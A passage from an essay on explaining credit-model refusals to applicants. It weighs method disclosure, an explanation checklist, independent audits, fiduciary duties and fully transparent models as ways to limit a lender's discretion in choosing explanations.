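### Disclosing the method and reference point

Barocas and colleagues argue that decision makers should, at an absolute minimum, disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law should require it. Goethals and colleagues support this disclosure until governments agree on standards. For the loan example, the disclosure could be short: "Your score was 20. We compared you with applicants who just reached 30. They earn $50,000 on average and have 5 years in the job. Income accounts for 2 of your 10 missing points, and years in the job for 8."

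In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a fuller version for researchers, a ten-item checklist. The first three items define the question by specifying the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the reference point. The next four describe the method, including how it fills in missing features and how much random sampling it involves. The last three cover the evidence: whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned, how faithful or stable it is, and which known weaknesses apply.

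The filled-in example is for a credit model with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases from the training data. It includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, a useful detail that ordinary reports often leave out. But its claim that there is no sampling error because the calculation is exact is true only for the 1,000 cases used.

The checklist would let an expert reproduce an attribution and see which question it answers. But a lender could complete it honestly after trying several reference points and keeping the one it liked best, because no item requires the lender to report whether a different one would have changed the main reason. Requiring this would make the checklist much more useful to applicants. The full list is still better suited to auditors, because few applicants would read ten technical items, and the FCA study gives some reason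 to fear that more detail would make them worse at judging decisions.

### Rules and outside checks

A rule that fixes the method in advance would limit the lender's power more. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, give the people affected a say, and require independent audits. A lender could then no longer choose an explanation after seeing the alternatives, and refusals by different lenders would be easier to compare.

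Such a rule would have to be more precise than the US commentary and have separate provisions for reasons and for advice. Even then, the lender could influence explanations through its choice of model. The rule would also reflect a choice that some applicants could reasonably reject, but they could know about it beforehand and argue for a different one.

Bordt and colleagues argue that auditors who can run the lender's model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. An auditor could, for example, change only the age on an application, or compare approval rates between groups using data that the lender didn't choose.

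This seems right for auditors, who can design their own tests instead of relying on the lender's. But Bordt and colleagues go too far in concluding that explanations then become useless. Most applicants can't run the model, and an odd explanation may be their first sign that they should ask for an audit.

### Duties of loyalty

Barocas and colleagues also suggest fiduciary duties, which legally oblige someone in a position of trust to act in another person's best interests. People tell their lawyers private things and let them make important decisions, but hardly anyone sees this as a loss of autonomy, because lawyers have these duties. If a lender had a similar duty when explaining a refusal, it couldn't choose the advice that earns it the most money, and it would have to mention the cheaper loan at 35 points.

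A duty of loyalty is better suited to explanations that advise applicants than to explanations that help them contest a decision. A lender with this duty would have to point applicants to the best evidence for a complaint against itself, which is a lot to expect and hard to enforce. Even with this duty, the lender would still have to ask each applicant what they can change. Legal scholars disagree about whether such duties suit companies that hold personal data.

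Barocas and colleagues propose learning which advice works by following refused applicants over time and recording what those who later succeeded had done. Such data would be better evidence than a distance metric, although changes that worked for others might not suit the next applicant.

### Models simple enough to show whole

A lender could avoid the problem of selection by using a model that it can show in full. Bordt and colleagues see no other way to remove all discretion from the company that runs the model, and Goethals and colleagues want more attention to such models where the stakes are high. Both groups expect these models to cause fewer problems with manipulation, but in 2022 Bordt and colleagues knew of no research that had tested simple models between parties with opposing interests. A lender may also object that a simple model predicts less accurately, or that a public formula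 helps competitors and people who want to game it.

In the FCA study, the people who saw the decision rule were the worst at spotting flawed logic, which is another reason for caution. But they saw only the rule behind one decision. The study didn't test people who had the whole model and could therefore try other inputs to see how the result changes.

Even if the lender in the loan example printed its whole formula in the refusal letter, the main reason for the refusal would still depend on the comparison group, and the smallest change that would get the loan approved would still depend on how the applicant weighs money against time. With the formula, though, the applicant could choose the comparison and check the result.

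It also makes it easier to ask for a real justification. The formula shows that the lender values one year in the job as much as $20,000 of income, and an applicant can ask why. Naming a feature wouldn't answer that question. The lender would need repayment records showing, for example, that people with an extra year in the job repay about as reliably as people who earn $20,000 more. The lender would also have to argue that judging people by how long they have held a job is fair.
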